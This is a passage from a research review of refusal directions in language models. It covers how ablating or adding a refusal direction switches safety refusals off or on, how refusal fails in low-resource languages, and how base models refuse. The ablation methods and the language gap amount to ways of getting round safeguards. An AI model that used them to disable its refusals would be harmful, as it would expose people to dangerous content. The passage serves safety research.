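| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English direction works in all four languages. The Belarusian direction works nearly as well in English and Belarusian, less well in Tajik, and hardly at all in Bashkir. The 95% interval for compliance in Bashkir (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the baseline, so the ablation may have had no effect there.

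Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusal in any language tested. That is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, whose direction nearly triples compliance in Belarusian and raises it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Still, the Tajik vector may not be a good refusal direction, since one of the control vectors that Wang and colleagues ablated in Llama also cut English refusals by almost half. A similar control in Qwen would show how much of the effect is specific to the Tajik direction.

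Addition isn't limited by the ceiling, because a high baseline leaves compliance plenty of room to fall. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model still answered nearly half of the requests it had answered before, much as Gemma did in Yoruba.

Ivanova attributes the weaker effect to a poor match between the model's internal representations of these languages and of English. Another possible explanation is that harmful Bashkir requests start further below the model's refusal threshold, so adding enough of the English direction to cause refusal in Belarusian may not be enough in Bashkir.

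*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) provides some evidence on how the strength of the intervention matters. The method raises an activation's projection on the English refusal direction to a chosen minimum. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a minimum of 30 increased refusals of harmful Yoruba requests by 4 percentage points, and a minimum of 70 increased them by 35. The stronger setting also made the model refuse 24% of harmless Yoruba requests. In Hausa, the model refused 50% of harmless requests, about the same share as of harmful ones. In Igala, another Nigerian language, the same setting increased refusals of harmful requests by 49 points, while the model refused only 6% of harmless ones.

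A manual check of 128 outputs suggests that many refusals in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were statements of uncertainty about the language. Faruna's results deserve less weight than Ivanova's, partly because the Arabic baseline is far from other measurements. Faruna reports that Qwen 2.5 7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests, whereas Wang and colleagues found about 84%. The prompts and scoring differ, but the gap is very large. Still, the manual check is a reason to treat the Bashkir and Tajik figures after the refusal direction is added with caution, since some of the new refusals may not be responses to harm at all.

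### Why the angle doesn't predict the effect

Ivanova compares the languages at layer 30, where the Belarusian refusal direction is close to the English one. The Bashkir direction is nearly perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01, and the Tajik direction also diverges widely. Harmful and harmless requests overlap more in all three languages than in English, with silhouette scores of 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir, against 0.356 in English.

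The Bashkir direction has a cosine of −0.01 with the English one, so by the formula $1 - c^2$ from the worked example, ablating it leaves 99.99% of the gap between the English averages. This fits the result in English, where ablating the Bashkir direction raised compliance by only one point. The cosine is the same both ways, so ablating the English direction should also leave 99.99% of the gap between the Bashkir averages at that layer. But it reduced Bashkir refusals from about 69 to 13. The gap between the Bashkir averages therefore probably doesn't trigger most Bashkir refusals.

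An invented example shows how transfer can become one-sided. Suppose a two-dimensional space has one axis that controls refusal and another that reflects a request's topic. In English, harmful requests lie 5 units further along the refusal axis than harmless ones, and the model refuses them. In Bashkir, all harmful requests lie 4 units further along the topic axis than harmless ones, but only 12% of them also move 5 units along the refusal axis. The Bashkir difference in means is then (0.6, 4), which has a cosine of 0.15 with the refusal axis. Ablating this Bashkir direction in English removes about 2% of the gap that causes refusals. Ablating the English direction in Bashkir removes all 5 units from each request that the model would have refused.

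Transfer therefore depends on how well the source vector matches the mechanism that the model uses in the target language. The angle between two languages' vectors measures this only if both vectors capture that mechanism. One-sided effects are also common outside refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steering toward thoroughness made one model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. A symmetric measure such as the cosine cannot correctly predict both effects in such a pair.

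A vector can also affect refusal without resembling the English direction. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised compliance in Belarusian by 19 points, even though the Belarusian direction is close to the English one and the Bashkir direction is not. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that each influence refusal but barely affect one another when ablated, so the Bashkir vector may act through a different mechanism.

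The comparison also depends on the layer. When Ivanova compares directions across the whole network, the similarity between Bashkir and English peaks around layers 35 to 40, later than the layer used for the English direction. For Tajik it peaks earlier, around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova takes this as a sign that both languages have a signal relevant to refusal, but at a different depth. That is plausible, but the highest value among many layers and token positions will be fairly high partly by chance. A stronger test would ablate Bashkir vectors taken from layer 30 and from layers 35 to 40 and compare the effects on refusal.

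### No direction of their own, or a failed estimate?

The failures could mean that Bashkir and Tajik have no refusal directions of their own, or that the method can't estimate them from prompts the model rarely refuses.

Ablating the English refusal direction cut refusals from about 69 to 13 in Bashkir and from 46 to 5 in Tajik. Most refusals in these languages therefore depend on the same direction as in English, which is evidence against a refusal mechanism specific to each language. Bashkir may have no separate direction because the shared one is sufficient. On this view, most harmful Bashkir requests fail to activate the shared direction, even if the model still represents them as harmful, as Aziz and colleagues argue for other low-resource languages.

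But a vector extracted from Bashkir prompts should then approximate the shared direction, and it doesn't. Poor estimation is a more convincing explanation here, because rare refusals undermine the method at several steps. First, few prompts pass the filter on refusal scores. By the same estimate as for Yoruba, about 31 prompts remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, while Belarusian has about 196, more than enough for the method.

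Small samples make the average less stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, on most of 36 datasets, a vector needed about 100 examples to reach a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 examples. However, Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions from 32 and 128 prompts had almost the same effect when added to Gemma's activations. They used prompts that the model clearly refused, so the kind of prompt may matter more than the number. If the few Bashkir prompts that pass the filter are mostly ones the model failed to understand, adding more prompts like them would still give the wrong direction.

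The filter also depends on identifying the tokens that begin a refusal in each language. Wang and colleagues identified these tokens from the model's own answers to harmful prompts. For Yoruba in Llama 3.1, they found the English word "I". When refusals are rare, the most distinctive opening may not belong to a refusal, and the method would then keep the wrong prompts. The method uses the same score to choose a candidate vector, so an error in the tokens affects both steps.

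The self-transfer results are the best evidence that the method failed to estimate the refusal direction in Bashkir and Tajik. It selects each vector for its effect in the source language, yet the Bashkir vector more than doubled refusals in Bashkir, and the Tajik vector left them unchanged in Tajik. Because neither vector works in its own language, their failure in English is weak evidence about whether these languages share a refusal mechanism with English.

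The same problem may affect the low overlap that Oppong and colleagues found between English and four African languages. The models they tested gave standard refusal phrases a total probability of about 1% on harmful prompts in those languages. The resulting vectors therefore describe how harmful and harmless prompts differ when the model almost never refuses, so they may contain little of a refusal direction.

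The model refuses more often in Belarusian than in Bashkir or Tajik, so there are more refused prompts to extract a direction from. It probably also understands Belarusian better, because Belarusian is close to Russian. Extracting the Belarusian direction from only 20 or 30 refused prompts could separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the language. If the direction still transfers, the number of prompts can't explain the failures in Bashkir and Tajik.

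Ivanova describes universality as a matter of degree, but three added languages in one model can't show where transfer starts to fail. Belarusian, at 24.7% compliance, is within the range of earlier tests, since a Korean direction worked in Llama despite 29% compliance. The next source language is Bashkir, at 87.9%. Yoruba falls between them at 61.5% in the same model, but Ivanova did not use it as a source. The pattern may also be specific to Qwen. The Yoruba direction transferred best in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba, so a Bashkir direction might transfer better there too.

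## Twenty-three languages: harm is recognised but not refused

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm in Swahili, or detected it without refusing. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. In June 2026, Aziz and colleagues tried to distinguish the two failures by measuring the activations of three chat models in 23 languages. A direction computed from well-resourced languages separated harmful from harmless requests, even in languages where the model answered most of the harmful ones.

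They added nine languages to PolyRefuse, the translated prompt set from the fourteen-language study, and grouped all 23 by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten languages, including English, Polish, Chinese and Japanese, each have more than 1%. Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian each have between 0.1% and 1%. Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba each have less than 0.1%.

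| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, medium-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma refuses 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen refuses only 22.9%. In Amharic, Qwen refuses 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there have no visible connection to harm. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some replies counted as answers to harmful requests in these languages may have been useless.

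### The high-resource direction in other languages

Aziz and colleagues pooled the activations from the ten high-resource languages and took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. They call the result a harmfulness direction, but they chose its layer by how ablating the direction affected refusal, which is also how a refusal direction's layer is chosen. At the best layer, ablating the direction cut refusals of harmful requests in those ten languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

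They then projected the prompts in every language onto this direction and calculated the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If we pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, the AUC is the probability that the harmful one has the larger projection:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big), \qquad s(x) = \hat{v}^\top x$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the pooled direction scaled to unit length. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every harmful prompt projects further along $\hat{v}$ than every harmless one. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the lowest scores were far above chance. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate.

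The combination is possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the projections. If every projection in Swahili fell by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but fewer harmful requests would reach the level at which the model refuses. Aziz and colleagues found such a shift in all three models, where harmful requests in low-resource languages project less far along the refusal direction.

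If low projections cause the failures, adding the direction should restore refusal. In Qwen, this restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a stronger addition than high-resource ones to reach their peak refusal rate. Qwen still answered some requests at any strength.

### A classifier that decides when to add the direction

Adding the direction to every request would also make the model refuse harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide when to add it. They computed a separate direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and described each prompt by its coordinates in the ten-dimensional space that these directions span. A logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, turns the coordinates into a score $g(x)$. They trained it on high-resource examples plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and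 used the same data to set a threshold $\tau$. During generation, the method changes the activation at one layer:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \lambda \hat{v} & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ x - \hat{v}\,\hat{v}^\top x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The strength $\lambda$ is the distance between the lower quartile of harmless projections and the upper quartile of harmful ones in the high-resource languages, so nobody has to tune it for each language.

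The researchers measured success as selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of 0. They compared their method with CAST, which adds a refusal vector when a prompt's activation passes a similarity threshold, and AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of two directions for each prompt. The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages.

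| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Classifier with 32 + 32 target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, same data | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, same data | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST does no better than the unmodified models. AdaSteer scores very low partly because of how the researchers adapted it to their data. With its own released training data, it averages about 29, which is higher but still below the unmodified models.

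The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. With high-resource data alone, its selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0, and with the extra examples it rose to 41.5. Llama also gained little from examples in a different low-resource language. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.628 with those examples and 0.804 with examples from the language itself. On a test set of 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, a classifier that labelled everything harmful would score about 0.70. In Gemma, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.908 and 0.912. A harm signal common to the low-resource languages is therefore well supported in Gemma and much less so in Llama.

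### Do low-resource languages lack a clear representation of harm?

Other researchers trace the failures to the model's representations. Wang and colleagues suggested that harmful and harmless requests overlap more outside English, and Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) took a similar view in *The Hidden Space of Safety*. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* also attributes the failures to insufficient separation between the two in low-resource languages.

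The disagreement is partly one of degree. An AUC of 0.85 means that 15% of harmful–harmless pairs are ranked in the wrong order, so a language can score far above chance and still be much worse than English. Aziz and colleagues' evidence rules out a complete absence of harm information as the explanation for many failures, but it doesn't show that harm is represented as well in other languages as in English.

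A more serious objection is that a direction could separate PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts by topic or vocabulary without representing harm. The harmless prompts are everyday instructions, while the harmful ones are mostly blunt requests for something dangerous. Balani and Panda (2026) tested this in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a linear classifier on English activations from Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to nine other languages without further training. With prompts like those in PolyRefuse, its AUC was at least 0.977 in every language.

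They then switched to XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts worded like dangerous ones and 200 unsafe counterparts. Scores for French and Spanish stayed at about 0.99, but Telugu fell to 0.791, Swahili to 0.786 and Amharic to 0.561, barely above chance. The average drop was 0.017 in high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. The pattern was similar in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B.

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades, but translation errors are another possible explanation. Safe prompts of this kind often depend on an English double meaning, such as "killing" a computer program, and a literal translation can make them alarming. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing the text. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet Telugu's AUC dropped five to ten times as much, so poor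 translation in general is unlikely to be the whole cause. But a literal mistranslation of "kill" translates back perfectly, so the check could easily miss the errors that matter most here.

They also trained no classifier on the target languages. They fitted the English classifier to 450 examples in more than 3,500 dimensions, so it may have learned features of English that don't carry over. The model could represent the same distinction in Telugu along another direction. Tokenisation could also contribute, because Qwen splits Telugu into about eight tokens per English word. When Balani and Panda controlled for tokenisation and translation quality, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, but nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

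Their result still makes the high AUCs weaker evidence that Qwen represents what makes a request harmful. The AUCs show that its activations distinguish a blunt harmful request from an everyday task in Swahili. But the models fail to refuse blunt requests in PolyRefuse, so trouble with deceptively worded prompts doesn't by itself explain those failures.

Aziz and colleagues also tried IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related regional languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The unmodified models refused 6 to 16% of them. With the classifier and the added direction, they refused 60 to 89%, and the classifier missed about 5% of the prompts. Machine translation can't explain this success. But IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts, so the researchers tested the classifier with harmless prompts from PolyRefuse. The objection about easy comparisons therefore applies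 here too.

### Is the information used?

A high AUC shows that a researcher can read a distinction from the activations. Later layers may still ignore it.

The study's random-direction control tests only the detection of harm. Aziz and colleagues calibrated a threshold for a random direction with the same target-language examples they used for their classifier, then compared the two. The classifier did better in all three models at every number of examples above zero. A well-placed threshold alone therefore doesn't explain its performance, and the high-resource directions do carry information about harm. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which uses ten dimensions while the control uses one. It also doesn't test whether adding a random vector of the same length would produce refusals in Swahili.

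Adding the refusal direction shows that later layers can turn it into a refusal in a low-resource language. It doesn't show that the model had already recognised the harm, because adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. In the steering method, the classifier, rather than the model, distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and its result determines how the model is steered.

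Ablation is better evidence that the model uses the direction, but only for requests that the model refuses, since otherwise there is no refusal to remove. Ablating the English direction removed most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model was using the shared direction when it did refuse.

Faruna's method provides a different test. It raises weak projections to a common minimum, so harmful and harmless requests have nearly equal projections on the English direction at that layer. In Igala, Qwen still refused far more of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones. If this result is sound, Qwen used information outside the English direction to distinguish the requests, and that information affected its answers. The Hausa results show no sign of such a distinction.

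Aziz and colleagues could not restore every refusal, and the failures suggest different problems in different models. The classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of the harmful low-resource prompts that Qwen still answered, so Qwen answered these even though the method had added the refusal direction. In Amharic, the extreme case, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused. Low projections therefore can't be the only problem. Either the link from the direction to refusal is weak in Amharic, or the intervention damaged the output and the judge counted garbled replies as answers.

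In Gemma, by contrast, the classifier had mislabelled 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. Most of Gemma's remaining failures therefore seem to come from not representing harm clearly, at least in the space that the classifier reads. Llama's failures split about evenly between the two patterns. The paper's title attributes low-resource failures to action and not representation, which describes Qwen's failures in Amharic better than Gemma's remaining ones.

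### English-only refusal training in twelve European languages

If languages share a refusal direction, training a model to refuse in English should also make it refuse in other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports the encouraging early result that English-only preference tuning also made models less toxic in other high- and medium-resource languages. The effect was predictable from how well a model matched sentences with their translations.

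Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusal directly. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 languages and pairs each harmful prompt with two answers, a preferred one that refuses and a harmful one. They trained on these pairs, starting from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had already removed from the weights. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text online than Amharic or Khmer.

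| Model and language group | Original chat model | Direction removed | Trained in English only | Trained in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, high-resource | 2.0% | 59.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 8B, low-resource | 18.5% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 70B, high-resource | 1.6% | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 70B, low-resource | 4.4% | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

Results from the larger model support their conclusion that English-only training is insufficient. After that training, the model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones. The number of examples probably doesn't fully explain why training in all 12 languages worked better, although it used twelve times as many as English alone. Training in the six high-resource languages used six times as many, and the model still gave harmful answers to 5.2% of prompts in the low-resource group.

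English-only training, though called "insufficient", still lowered harmful answers in the low-resource group from 68.7% to 9.1% in the larger model and from 59.0% to 3.3% in the smaller one. In the smaller model, it lowered them further than training in all 12 languages did. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, probably because the model had learned to refuse in English whatever the language of the request.

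The effect of training in one language also carried over unevenly to others. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained only in English, 6.2% of its answers in Latvian were harmful, compared with 8.1% when it was trained in Latvian. When it was trained only in Latvian, 35% of its answers in English were harmful.

These results are probably better than they would be for a model that had never learned to refuse. The original models had already learned to refuse in many languages, and removing one direction then weakened refusal in all 12. English-only training may have partly undone that edit, which would restore refusal in every language at once. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure the direction after training, so their results don't show whether it returned.

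### Arabic and African languages

Refusal training can fail to carry over fully even within one language. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (August 2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, mixed with ordinary helpful examples. They tested the models on Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters. Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 69.9% to 92.4% on a benchmark mainly in Modern Standard Arabic, but only from 30.0% to 43.3% in Arabizi. All five models refused more harmful prompts in Arabizi after the training, but none reached 90%.

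The exact gap is uncertain because the Arabizi prompts came from a separate, synthetic test set and the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 77.5% of the Arabizi answers. Still, a model that processes a spelling poorly can fail to refuse harmful prompts written in it, even if its underlying concept of harm is the same. Refusal directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well on the main Arabic benchmark, with AUCs of 0.909 to 0.956.

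Zbib and colleagues also trained the models on refusals alone. Within 30 steps, all five were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts. Making a model refuse more is easy, so a rise in refusals in a new language is weak evidence of safety unless the model still answers harmless requests.

The August studies of African languages are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. Oppong and colleagues found that in Qwen 2.5, harmful Swahili prompts projected slightly less far along the English direction than harmless ones did. That would normally give an AUC of about 0.5 or lower, whereas Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in every language. Oppong and colleagues used different prompts, a direction computed from English alone and a fixed layer, and any of these could explain the conflict. If the difference in prompts explains it, that supports Balani and Panda's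 point that separation depends heavily on which requests a researcher compares.

Oppong and colleagues also describe a harmful request that Mistral answered in fluent Swahili. They argue that the model understood the intent but did not connect it to refusal. The answer shows that Mistral understood what the user wanted, but not that it represented the request as harmful.

Faruna's results better support a shared direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, raising projections on the English direction increased refusals by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, although Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless requests in that model. Faruna also reports that the method fails for Arabic on every model, which conflicts with the fourteen-language study, but the Arabic figures are unreliable. For Llama 3 8B, they combine a baseline refusal rate of 90% with a rise of 21 points, which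 would put the rate above 100%.

The gap also appears in a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35 to 55% in the same four languages (Faruna 2026, *LSR*). The test used only 14 prompts per language. The English prompts were direct, while the others often came with a cultural or historical pretext, so the gap reflects the framing as well as the language.

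### How a shared direction can coexist with poor carry-over

Harmful requests in different languages can activate the same refusal direction to different degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the projection of its activations onto this direction exceeds 3. Harmful requests average 5 in English and 2 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 0 in both, so the model answers most harmful Swahili requests. Ablating the direction ends refusal in English, and adding 2 units starts it in Swahili, so the direction works in both languages.

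More English training may not change this. Once the model refuses nearly all the harmful English prompts in its training data, those prompts cause little further change, and Swahili stays at 2. If the model still answers some of them, training can correct that in different ways. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1.5 would also help in Swahili, at some risk of refusing harmless requests. Making early layers respond more strongly to harmful English wording could raise the English average to 7 but leave Swahili at 2. Swahili examples would train the weak part of the process directly, which may be why training in all 12 languages helped the larger Llama model.

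Some evidence suggests that the signal depends on the language of the request. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to find safety features, which predict harmful or harmless answers, and language features, which identify the language of a prompt. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, many safety features point in directions similar to those of language features. Ablating safety features could also change the language of the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of feature are largely separate.

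This matches Gemma's much better refusal in low-resource languages, but three models are too few to establish a link. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own autoencoders for Llama and Qwen but used Google's for Gemma, so part of the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. Their eight languages included none of the six in which Aziz and colleagues found the weakest refusal.

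The low projections fit the strengthening account, in which languages share a refusal mechanism but activate it to different degrees. They fit the connection account equally well if the model's recognition of harm weakens. Qwen's results in Amharic somewhat favour the connection account, because the model often fails to refuse even after the intervention supplies the missing signal.

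## Base models that already refuse: Gemma 2, Qwen 1.5 and LLaMA 1

In 2024, researchers found that some base models refuse about half of the harmful requests they receive, and that harmful prompts activate a chat model's refusal direction in its base model too. In two of the three base models that Kissane and colleagues tested, the refusals depended on the chat model's refusal direction. Researchers had previously assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, since a base model just continues text.

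### The chat model's direction in the base model

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the corresponding base models, such as Llama 3 8B. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through both versions of each model and computed the cosine similarity between each last-token activation and the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

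This shows that the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model, but not that it has any effect there, because Arditi and colleagues neither ablated nor added it in the base models. They also gave those models only instructions, each followed by a line break, with nothing to suggest that an assistant would reply. They state in the same appendix that base models don't refuse harmful requests. If so, the direction was active in models that weren't refusing.

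To see how that could happen, suppose one axis of the residual stream represents harm and another represents the decision to refuse. In the chat model, harmful requests lie 4 units further along the harm axis than harmless ones and 3 units further along the refusal axis. The difference in means is (4, 3), so the unit direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the gap along it is 5. In the base model, the gap is still 4 units along the harm axis but zero along the refusal axis. The gap along the chat model's direction is then 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, even though nothing in the base model leads to refusal.

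The appendix is therefore evidence against a version of the construction account in which safety training creates the whole direction. But it doesn't show which of the connection and strengthening accounts is right, because a base model with a weak refusal mechanism would produce similar results.

### Ablation and addition in three base models

Kissane and colleagues ran the missing causal tests in September 2024. They compared the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B with their chat versions, using Vicuna 7B as the chat version of LLaMA 1. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had it generate the most probable token at each step.

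The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals were selective.

For each pair of models, the researchers used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one refusal direction from the base version and another from the chat version. They applied both directions to the base model. When adding a direction, they changed only the layer it came from, with an adjustable strength. When ablating it, they removed it at every layer and token.

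Adding a direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but also made them refuse everyday instructions. Directions from the base and chat models usually produced slightly different wording. Ablating a direction tests what a base model already uses more clearly than adding one does.

Ablating either direction nearly eliminated refusals in the Gemma and Qwen base models. This is the best evidence for the strengthening account in these two models, but it isn't conclusive. Refusal phrases would also disappear if ablation made the models incoherent, and the study reports no control with random vectors. The researchers did read through the answers, so widespread nonsense is unlikely.

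LLaMA 1 differed from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 in that ablating the refusal direction did not significantly reduce its refusals, although adding the direction worked. Ablating the refusal direction of Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, ended Vicuna's refusals, but ablating LLaMA 1's direction in Vicuna did not. Forward transfer, from base model to chat model, therefore failed under ablation, as it also does in Llama 3.1. Kissane and colleagues report the forward test only for LLaMA 1 and Vicuna, so their Gemma and Qwen results support only half of the strengthening account's prediction, the transfer from chat model to base model.

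Newer work ablates parts of the network instead of a direction. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a mask that assigns each neuron either to the circuit or to the remainder. The training objective was for the circuit to reproduce refusals and the remaining neurons to reproduce harmful answers.

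The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. The intact base models refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a separate set of harmful requests. They refused none of these requests when the circuit was removed and all of them when only the circuit was left. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect on harmful answers.

The search partly builds this result in, because it selects neurons whose removal leads to harmful answers. A circuit that refuses every harmful request, including those that the full model answers, may also have lost the ability to tell requests apart. Still, the circuit isn't arbitrary. Separate searches in Llama 3 8B gave circuits with an average overlap of 26%, measured as the neurons in both circuits divided by the neurons in either. For two random sets that each contain a share $d$ of all neurons, the expected overlap is about

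$$\frac{d^2}{2d - d^2} = \frac{d}{2 - d}$$

With $d = 0.0074$, this is only 0.4%. The searches therefore keep finding some of the same neurons, though many different sets can work.

Yu and colleagues also tried confining later safety training to the circuit. In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 50.3% to an average of 5.5%. Training an equally large random set of neurons lowered it to 20.3%. Training worked better where refusal already existed, which supports the strengthening account. But training random neurons still removed more than half of the harmful answers, so safety training can evidently also produce refusals through parts of the network that weren't already used for refusal.

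### Incompetent refusals

LLaMA 1's refusals are often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, tends to give long, moralising explanations. When Kissane and colleagues added the base model's refusal direction during harmless requests, LLaMA 1 often responded that it didn't understand or couldn't help, which they call an "incompetent refusal". Adding the chat model's direction produced these responses less often.

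A co-author of the study later suggested that these answers come from the internet, where people very often write that they are sorry, they can't help and they don't know how. A base model could learn this response without learning any rule about harm.

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. The three base models refused 3% of harmless requests on average, so LLaMA 1 can't have refused more than about a tenth of those. If incompetence fully explained its refusals, it should have refused many more harmless requests. Its refusals therefore follow harm to some extent, or something that usually accompanies harm, possibly difficulty. Writing malware is a less familiar task than listing the benefits of exercise, and a weak model might more often continue an unfamiliar request with a statement such as "I don't know."

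Incompetent refusals may also explain why ablation failed. The difference in means should mostly capture harm, or the topics and wording associated with it. If LLaMA 1 refuses because the task looks too hard, a direction computed from feasible and infeasible tasks might work better. Kissane and colleagues suggest that LLaMA 1 may need different data of this kind, or a different method. Joad and colleagues later found a similar division in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating the direction for safety refusals left in place many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

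There are other explanations. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeats the instruction, and its weaker abilities may make any direction harder to estimate. Its refusals may also depend on several directions. The results show that a base model can refuse without relying on the direction its chat version uses, but they don't show which explanation is right.

### Contamination of the pretraining data

The main objection to the study is that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 may not be true base models. Both appeared after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when chatbot transcripts had begun to spread across the web. A model pretrained on such transcripts can learn to copy ChatGPT's refusals, in which case its refusal mechanism would come indirectly from OpenAI's safety training.

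Developers may also add material of this kind deliberately. The technical report for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that included instructions for many tasks and text written by earlier Qwen models. Qwen 1.5 may have been trained on similar data, but its developers disclosed too little to confirm this. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to make unsafe answers less likely.

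Filtering seems the weakest of these explanations, because deleting harmful text doesn't supply examples of refusal. It could still make refusal relatively more likely by removing the alternatives. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Pretraining only on the safest text raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 43.8%. This was measured after instruction training and further training on mathematics, so it reflects how well safety lasts, not how often the base model refuses.

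Removing harmful answers from training data doesn't by itself teach a model to withhold them, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Safe Data*. They built an artificial world of drugs and health effects, in which a model could learn that a drug causes heart failure but never saw an answer telling someone which drug to use to cause it. The trained model refused direct requests for such answers, but gave them in 30.6% of cases when the researchers supplied the start of a compliant answer. It had inferred which drug would cause a given harm from harmless statements about the drugs' effects.

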